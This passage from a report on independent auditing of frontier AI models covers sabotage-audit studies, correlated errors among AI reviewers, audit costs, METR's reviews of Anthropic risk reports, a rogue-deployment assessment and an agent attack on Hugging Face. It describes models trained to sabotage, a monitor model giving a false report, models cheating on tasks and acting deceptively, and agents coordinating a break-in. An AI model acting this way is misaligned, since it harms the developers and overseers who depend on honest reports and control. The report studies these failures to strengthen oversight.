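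The AI investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the model under test, raised this to 58 per cent. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the toughest training against confessing. An AI investigator's success rate therefore means little unless readers know how the model was trained to have the behaviour.

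The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right. A real reviewer with ten theories would still have to work out which one to believe. All 56 models had something hidden in them, so the study can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model with nothing hidden.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

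Petri's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear evidence against the other two, and it nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman caught those two by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. Two hours is very little compared with the 160 person-hours that the blue team in the sandbagging exercise spent on five models. However, these saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and one of them wrote out its plan to sabotage Anthropic in its reasoning. The result is good evidence that an AI agent and an expert together can catch a careless saboteur, but little evidence of whether they could catch a careful one.

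### Why ten copies are not ten reviewers

Since copies are cheap, a reviewer may be tempted to run ten of them and treat their agreement as strong confirmation. Suppose each reviewer's error has variance v and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation c. The average of n reviewers then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)c) / n. The average of m fully independent reviewers would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

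n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Ten reviewers count as ten if c is 0, but as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, if c is 0.6. Even a hundred copies would then be barely more informative than ten, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / c, which is about 1.7 here.

Different models share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers product labels for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasts.

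| Study | Reviewers | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.77 | 1.2 |

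None of these tasks is a safety evaluation, though Hossain and colleagues repeated their measurement on a set of safety questions and got a correlation of 0.60 for the same three leading models. The effective number also only summarizes how much averaging reduces error, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

In Kohli's results, all nine models on the panel gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9 per cent. Nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never all give the same wrong answer. The panel's majority was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model.

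This problem seems to be getting worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate ones. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right more than 90 per cent of the time on general questions, but two of them would make the same mistake nearly eight times as often as independent judges.

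Human reviewers aren't independent either, since they go to the same universities and read the same papers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent reviewers, compared with 1.2 for three AI systems.

Extra copies of an AI reviewer are more useful in a search than in a vote. If each copy has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden behaviour and the copies succeed or fail independently, at least one of ten will find it 89 per cent of the time. If they all have the same blind spot for it, no number of copies will find it. Anthropic's hidden-objective game probably falls between these cases. Combining many agents that each won 13 per cent of the time raised the success rate to 42 per cent, about what four independent attempts would give, although the AI that combined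 the findings may also have discarded some correct answers.

### A model that reviews its own family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so they are especially likely to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference for leading models, with correlations of 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers. Adding a second reviewer model from another developer therefore may or may not help catch errors the first one missed.

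A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. In most tests this would make models from the judge's own family look better, but in a test of danger it can make them look worse. According to Jin and colleagues, when GPT-4o-mini rated how usable dangerous content was, it scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other judges did. For other families the difference was 1.4 to 2.6 points. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini treated the GPT answers as unusually clear and complete, and therefore more usable.

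The more serious worry is that a model with bad tendencies might approve a successor that shares them. Treutlein and colleagues say that Anthropic already uses Claude models to help assess the alignment of new ones. In their own study, they used one of the harmless versions to judge how often the five models committed sabotage. In the audit, Bowman found a transcript in which that version, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. One transcript doesn't discredit the measurements, but a third party would have good reason to repeat them with another developer's model.

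### Finding out what AI reviewers miss

All of these problems would be much worse if nobody could measure them. Planted errors are the most direct way to do so. Suppose a review team hides 100 known faults in a set of transcripts and two AI reviewers each miss 20. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same fault about 4 times. If they both miss 14, the correlation is

(0.14 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

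and the pair counts as about 1.2 reviewers. Now suppose a person misses 30 of the faults, but only 8 of those are among the first model's 20. Pairing that model with the person leaves 8 faults undiscovered, while pairing it with the second model leaves 14. The person is the better partner despite being the worse reviewer. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and the results of Sheshadri and colleagues show how much depends on the planting, so a team should plant faults in several ways.

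Mixing models helps if they are different enough. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote's accuracy rose from 90 to 91.5 per cent, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3. On the safety questions the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71 per cent, though that is still fairly low. Hossain and colleagues suggest choosing a voting method by testing it on a small set of examples with trusted answers, which seems wiser than assuming that a bigger or more varied panel will be better.

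Humans need to check only a small sample of transcripts to estimate a judge's typical error. The 50 conversations that experts graded for Jin and colleagues were enough to put the judge's average excess at roughly 17 to 31 points. Small samples are much worse for catching rare mistakes. If a judge misgrades one transcript in a thousand, a random sample of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including one. Human reviewers should therefore divide their time between the transcripts that the judge rated most worrying, as Bowman did, and a random sample of those it rated harmless, because they won't find the faults that the judge misses if they read only what it flagged.

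## What a review costs and how much it can cover

People's time is probably the largest cost of most reviews, even when AI systems read most of the transcripts. Reviewers rarely publish their budgets, so the best available cost figures come from researchers who ran similar tests for other reasons.

### What each part costs

Model usage is the easiest part to price. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks for AI agents, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000. That averages roughly $490 per run of one model on one benchmark, but costs vary widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a range of $7.80 to $2,829 for one pass through GAIA, a test for general assistants, and about $9,500 for PaperBench, the paper-replication test. Spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. On a test of web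 browsing, one agent solved 40 per cent of tasks for $1,577 and another solved 42 per cent for $171.

These prices are uncertain. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that the costs on a public leaderboard differed from standardised estimates by a factor of up to 11.7. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a figure of $46,000 for 242 runs, but it used the same leaderboard's runs plus some that its maintainers had added later. The figure is therefore not an independent reproduction of the $40,000 total, although Hugging Face cites it as one.

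Hugging Face points out that running everything eight times to measure reliability would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. But a reviewer usually has only one model to test, and one model's share of the $320,000 would be about $36,000.

Longer runs can raise the bill much further. Suppose the model in the invented hacking test may use 2.5 million tokens on each of the 40 tasks, the limit in the government institutes' joint hacking exercise. It can then use at most 100 million tokens. At $15 per million, the price of text sent to Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, that comes to $1,500. With a limit of 50 million tokens per task, one pass could cost $30,000. (The text a model writes costs five times as much as the text it receives, but successful attempts stop before the limit.)

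The higher limit is often worth paying for. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved around 8 per cent of its hacking tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about 4 hours, up from about 40 minutes. Doubling the limit made almost no difference in the joint exercise, but AISI finds that newer models make much better use of extra tokens than older ones.

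If the task is itself AI research, the agent's experiments can cost more than running the agent. By July 2026, METR had spent more than $10,000 on a study in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model (METR, 2026). Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks its harness was probably inefficient.

Human baselines cost more because people work slowly and some of their attempts are unusable. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals had their screens recorded and earned bonuses for finishing tasks and for finishing them quickly. The researchers kept 286 of about 460 attempts, dropping those that failed, broke the rules or involved tasks outside their set. METR's study of AI research valued skilled labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, a baseline in which three people each attempt 40 hacking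 tasks averaging five hours would cost $90,000 before bonuses. It is cheaper to ask experts how long the work would take, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does for some tasks.

A trial that measures what people can do with a model's help is even more expensive. One of the organisers of such a trial put its cost at $1.9 million in an account published by METR (2026). Active Site, a research group, gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work, some with an AI model's help and the rest with only the internet. The trial took four people more than a year. The model made no significant difference to how many novices completed all three core tasks, which surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts. The same organiser estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to build and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million,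 so writing a new test isn't always cheaper than running a trial.

If staff time costs $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000, and the blue team's 240 person-hours in the sandbagging exercise would have cost $36,000. Specialists may charge more, but grading alone needn't take much of their time. At that rate, a virologist who spends 15 minutes on each of 50 transcripts would charge under $2,000. Specialists spend far longer designing tasks or attacking a model by hand. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, says that manual attacks usually cover fewer areas than automated tests and try each scenario only once, because of the effort involved.

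I know of no published price for secure facilities. AISI regularly has testers try to break into its systems, limits what each group of staff can see, and uses code names for developers and testing exercises. A reviewer has to pay for most of this no matter how many reviews it does, so the cost per review is highest for small organisations.

The developer's own staff time has no published price either. AISI wants regular technical discussions, before and during testing, with the developer's staff who know the model best. Five engineers each giving half a day a week for eight weeks would spend 160 hours, or $24,000 at the same rate. The developer may care more about losing their time just before a launch than about the money.

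Hugging Face argues that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. But the organiser of the Active Site trial says the main barrier to running trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations. Both are probably right, because they have different reviewers in mind. A $9,500 PaperBench run may be unaffordable for a doctoral student, but it is a minor expense for an organisation that can run a $1.9 million trial.

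### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues have published rough prices for whole audits, based on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access | Who does the work | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost |
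|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system over the internet, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | One organisation or a small team | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
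| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to systems' internal workings, samples of logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors if needed | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
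| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Several accredited auditors and an oversight body | Most concealment, and major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware | Lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Deliberate deception, even fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

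Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty and don't break them down. The estimates fit the hourly rate above fairly well. At that rate, a team of six costs $288,000 for eight weeks, close to the bottom of the AAL-1 range, and about $940,000 for six months, close to the AAL-2 figure. A budget of $1 million would not pay for a new trial like Active Site's.

Auditors first reproduce a sample of the developer's internal evaluations at AAL-2. Rerunning a test often costs less than designing one, but it requires access to the developer's code, data and settings, so it is left to the more expensive level. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, read documents and interview key staff, but they accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. An AAL-1 audit that finds no dangerous abilities is therefore little evidence that the developer's published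 scores are correct. Such an audit would probably have missed the scoring bug in the hacking example.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment.

### What a sample of reruns can find

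Suppose a developer has run 40 evaluations, 4 of them are flawed, and a rerun always exposes a flaw. If the reviewer picks 5 at random, each flawed evaluation is more likely to fall outside the sample than inside it. The chance that all four do so is

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) × (32/37) ≈ 0.57

so the reviewer finds at least one flaw with probability 0.43. In general, for N evaluations with d flawed ones and a sample of n,

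P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Real reruns miss some flaws. If each flaw in the sample shows up with probability q, the formula becomes

P = 1 − Σ p(k) × (1 − q)^k

where p(k) is the probability that the sample contains exactly k flawed evaluations, and the sum runs over every possible k. The table below shows the effect of q = 0.5. Its last column covers the case where two of the four flaws are bugs in the scoring code, which a rerun can't expose.

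| Evaluations rerun | Every flaw shows | Each flaw shows half the time | Two of the four flaws never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A reviewer can find no flaws in a sample even when many of the evaluations are flawed. If 9 of the 40 evaluations were flawed, a random sample of 10 would miss all of them about one time in twenty, even with perfect detection. With a sample of 5, the chance of missing every flawed evaluation would be about the same if 17 were flawed. Finding one flawed evaluation is also much easier than finding all of them. If 4 of the 40 were flawed, a reviewer who reran 10 at random would catch only one on average.

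The chance of finding a flaw falls if the developer influences the sample. Suppose it withholds 15 evaluations for security reasons, and three of the four flawed ones are among them. A reviewer who reruns 10 of the remaining 25 has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw, instead of 70 per cent. If the developer picks all ten and knows where the flaws are, the chance can fall to zero. Withholding can hide flaws even if the developer is honest, because it has good reason to withhold tests with dangerous content, and fewer people will have checked those tests for mistakes. The reviewer should therefore get a complete list of evaluations, including unpublished ones, before drawing the sample, and should rerun sensitive evaluations on the developer's premises if they can't be taken elsewhere.

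Reviewers can improve on random selection by using their judgement. If a reading review narrows the search to 20 suspicious evaluations and three of the four flawed ones are among them, rerunning 10 of the 20 will find at least one flaw 89 per cent of the time. But reviewers can infer little from these results about the evaluations outside the suspicious group, so it makes sense to choose some by suspicion and others at random. Any evaluation that decides whether the model may be released should be in the sample, since a random draw of 10 would leave it out three times in four.

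### Spending a fixed budget

The cost of each kind of check depends on the test, but rough assumptions show how much a budget can cover. Suppose a rerun takes an engineer two days and $1,600 of model usage, for a total of $4,000. A rebuild takes four weeks and $6,000 of usage, for a total of $30,000. An own-method test takes two people nine weeks and $12,000 of usage, for a total of $120,000. A reviewer with $120,000 could then afford 30 reruns, four rebuilds or one own-method test.

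Thirty reruns would almost certainly find at least one of the four flaws if reruns could expose them all. If two were scoring bugs, which reruns don't expose, the chance would be 94 per cent. Rerunning is the best choice when the reviewer suspects careless work or selective reporting across many results. Four evaluations chosen at random for rebuilding would include a flawed one only 36 per cent of the time, so rebuilding makes sense only for results that the release decision depends on, particularly if the scoring is complicated.

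A test that uses the reviewer's own method is better for finding faults that all the evaluations share. If the developer limited every evaluation to 30 steps, one new test with 300 steps could cast doubt on all the results. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirming a few of the developer's results may be enough when a model is far from a danger threshold, but that a model near or above one may also need tests by different methods.

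A reviewer can decide how much testing to do as results come in. AISI's pilot approach began with quick automated tests and moved to more intensive ones if the results were concerning or surprising. This saves money on harmless models, but if the quick tests miss a dangerous ability, the intensive ones may never be run. If the quick tests miss it 30 per cent of the time, the whole process will miss it at least that often, however good the later tests are. AISI regards the reliability of its quick tests as an open question. A reviewer could measure it by running the intensive tests on a few models that had passed the quick ones.

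Shortcuts can make each test cheaper. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studied running only some of a benchmark's tasks. According to Hugging Face, keeping those that 30 to 70 per cent of past attempts solved cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the ranking of the models. But a reviewer usually needs to know whether one model exceeds a threshold, and leaving out the easiest and hardest tasks changes its score. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead predicts whether an attempt will succeed and stops it early. It kept success rates close to the originals on three benchmarks, which makes it more useful here, but a safety reviewer should be wary of stopping an attempt that might succeed if given more time.

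Hugging Face prefers that evaluators publish complete logs in a shared format, so that others don't pay for the same runs again. Reviewers benefit most from this if they spend the savings on new runs.

### The days before a release

Even a reviewer with plenty of money may not have enough time. AISI's quick automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests that needed more manual work took one to two weeks, and full attacks by experts or trials with people took several weeks or more. The organiser of the Active Site trial says that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Developers launched four new frontier models while that trial was running. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, less time than AISI needed for its quick tests with checks and a report.

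Extra computers can shorten some of the work. Kapoor and Stroebl's software cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Adding reviewers saves less time, because each one has to learn how the new model behaves and someone has to reconcile their findings.

Most of the work is best done before the model arrives. AISI writes, reviews and approves its tests in advance, along with a draft of the report, and leaves only the final prompts and settings until it has access. The Frontier Model Forum says reviews of a developer's methods are most valuable early, when the developer can still change its tests. A reviewer could also fix the scoring code then, using an older model.

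AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version of the model similar to the one the developer will release. This would give it several more weeks for testing. However, the last stage of training could change the behaviour that matters, and AISI says nobody has settled how similar the two versions must be. At a minimum, the reviewer should repeat the most important tests on the final model.

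Some studies will always take too long to finish before a release. One proposal, in the account of the Active Site trial, is to run large trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker tests that accompany each launch. This works if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, but not if anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. For such models, the trial should come before release, even if that delays the launch.

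### Will automation make reviews cheaper?

Brundage and colleagues expect that audit prices could fall through automation and by spreading equipment costs over many audits. An AI agent could do most of the two days' work in the rerun above, so the main remaining cost would be the $1,600 of model usage. At $2,000 per rerun, the reviewer could do all 40 for $80,000 instead of drawing a sample.

But they also point out that missing a problem does more harm as models become more dangerous, so it may be appropriate to spend more computing power on audits, which could cancel out the savings. METR (2026), a review of ways to measure agents' ability, offers some evidence for this. It quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that any fixed level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while performance at the frontier keeps requiring more spending. Repeating an old test on an old model therefore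 gets cheaper, but reviewers have to test new models on harder tasks.

AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown about 5.9-fold a year. The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the task's length to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. If both patterns hold, a test at the limit of a model's ability will need about 3.5 to 5.9 times as many tokens each year, and the price per token will have to fall by 71 to 83 per cent a year to keep the test's cost constant. The relationship between length and tokens may change as models become more efficient, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks.

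Even with this growth, model usage may remain cheap compared with people. Redwood Research looked at the longest tasks that successive leading models complete half the time, and found that the cost of running the models has not risen relative to the cost of paying a person for the same task. Capping the spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in the length of those tasks. For a task that takes a professional a week, that cap would be about $190, while one human attempt for the baseline would cost $6,000. Automating the model's side of such a test would therefore save little. Reviewers could save more by using experts' estimates of how long the work takes instead of human attempts, but this would make the comparison with people less reliable.

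## What outside reviewers of frontier developers have checked so far

Since October 2025, METR has published several reviews of frontier developers, with enough detail about its process to show what it checked itself and what it took on trust. METR distinguishes between criticising a developer's case and building its own case about how dangerous the models are, which it calls holistic assessment. A critic can show that an argument is weak, but the developer has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. METR acted as a critic in its three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and built its own case in its May 2026 report on four developers.

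### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk was very low. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them. It also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

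According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small team began work on 20 August and published its verdict on 28 October, about ten weeks later. The team had the unredacted report, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier ruling that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

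METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and another was that it knew of no way to get better performance from the model that it hadn't told METR about. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic let it contact people privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one employee. That employee's account broadly matched the company's answers, but one person is unlikely to know about all ten subjects.

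The checklist still exposed a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The answer mattered because Anthropic used this reasoning as evidence about what the model was trying to do. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later attributed the error to miscommunication inside Anthropic. Anthropic was apparently being honest, but METR learned of the error only because it asked a follow-up question.

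METR could not check some of the other answers. Part of the case for low risk was that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. To support this, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic also shared some of the method, but METR could not verify the figure. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own collection of bad behaviour by AI agents, but decided that the examples were too different from what the software was designed to detect.

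METR re-derived very little for this review. It had already measured the length of software tasks Claude models could complete, but for another purpose.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had revised its report. One remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage, which METR said current models might be capable of if a company took no precautions. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 had not recognised the alignment tests as tests. It still accepted the report's conclusion about risk, mainly because the model's abilities were so limited, a reason that won't apply to much more capable models.

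METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that a developer could have gamed the review. Its agreement is good evidence that Anthropic's argument was sound if the facts were as Anthropic described them, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic described the facts accurately.

### Claude Opus 4.6

The next review was faster. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March, and METR sent it an updated review for a publication check the next day. In those three weeks, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points.

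Revisions to Anthropic's report allowed METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. METR (2026) published both versions of the review and recommends the earlier one because it covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. Like Singapore's first score on GSM8K, the earlier review lets readers see how good the work was before anyone helped.

METR had more evidence of its own this time. While measuring the length of tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, it had found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. On a separate set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10 per cent of runs, probably over twice the rate of Opus 4.5. METR warns that neither comparison is rigorous. In the first, it used different infrastructure and methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

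These results strengthened METR's main criticism, which concerned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, or how likely it was to detect bad behaviour. Outside testers had also seen Opus 4.6 behave deceptively in a simulated business. None of this was very serious, but the assessment had missed some of it, so METR suspected it had missed other things too. METR also expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected its behaviour. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

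The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three of them first said that better tools were likely to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which left none of the 16 believing it could happen. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

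The survey would have been weak evidence even without this problem. If a share p of all staff held the opposite view, the chance that none of 16 randomly chosen employees would hold it is (1 − p)¹⁶, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 17 per cent. A unanimous answer from 16 people is therefore compatible with about one employee in six disagreeing. Even if all the employees agreed, they could be wrong.

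METR again had to accept some answers without checking them. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for any that rewarded power-seeking. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the environments, but that a basic human check had found no sign that these were worse than the rest. After learning this and other details of the scan, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

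Anthropic also told METR that one of Anthropic's own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability at a worrying task. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Both reactions seem right. Nothing METR describes doing in its review would have exposed the problems if Anthropic hadn't mentioned them.

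METR agreed overall that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model, so a reviewer deciding before the release would have had a weaker case for the same conclusion.

Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the whole review. METR did reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

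### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

In a separate risk report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed that section of the report and published its findings in May. It had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and, again, answers to over two dozen questions. METR noted that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its own suites of AI research tests and its monitoring for signs of faster progress.

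METR (2026) concluded that this evidence did not support the argument. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR's broader objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating it completely.

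METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating such a field. A reviewer with no tests of its own might therefore have rejected a conclusion that was probably correct. METR's own tests clearly affected the verdict in this review, unlike in the review of the pilot report.

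METR then wrote an updated review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It again recommended the original version and promised another update if changes in the public report materially affected its opinion.

### Four developers at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR itself chose this question. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to the release of any model, which let METR examine systems that the public couldn't use.

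Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and METR ran its own evaluations on them. The companies also supplied private information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its tests of public models, the developers' system cards, and the results of an exercise in which one of its people tried to find weaknesses from inside Anthropic.

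METR then asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but could not have made it very hard for the company to shut down. METR expected this to become considerably easier for them in the following months. According to The Decoder, the report also documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies.

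The companies could not veto the report, which was an improvement on the terms for Opus 4.6. But any company could silently leave the pilot before approving the release of its private information. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, METR finds something alarming at four of them, and two of those four leave. The report would then describe alarming findings at two of eight companies (25 per cent) instead of four of ten (40 per cent). There is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, but the terms were designed so that outsiders would not know if one had.

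Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR promised to mention a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any notice in the text. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

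METR was unusually frank about its incentives. It acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with AI companies had influenced the silent exit option and some smaller decisions. It was fairly slow to dispute redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary caution, and few readers will have lost much by it, but avoiding comparisons is a bigger loss. No one was better placed than METR to tell a government which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and METR chose not to make the answer obvious. It says it stands by its conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer rules about what companies must disclose.

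### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They originally had two days at OpenAI's offices at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

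The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues pointed out that this set was incomplete, and on their third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used an unauthorised message board during the attack. The investigators also had the more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on the board.

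Wijk and colleagues then checked the new data for gaps. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. If they had traced all 100 messages, they could have been 95 per cent confident that the true share was at least 97 per cent, so the sample was just about large enough to support the claim. On the third visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was part of an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a stage of the agents' project.

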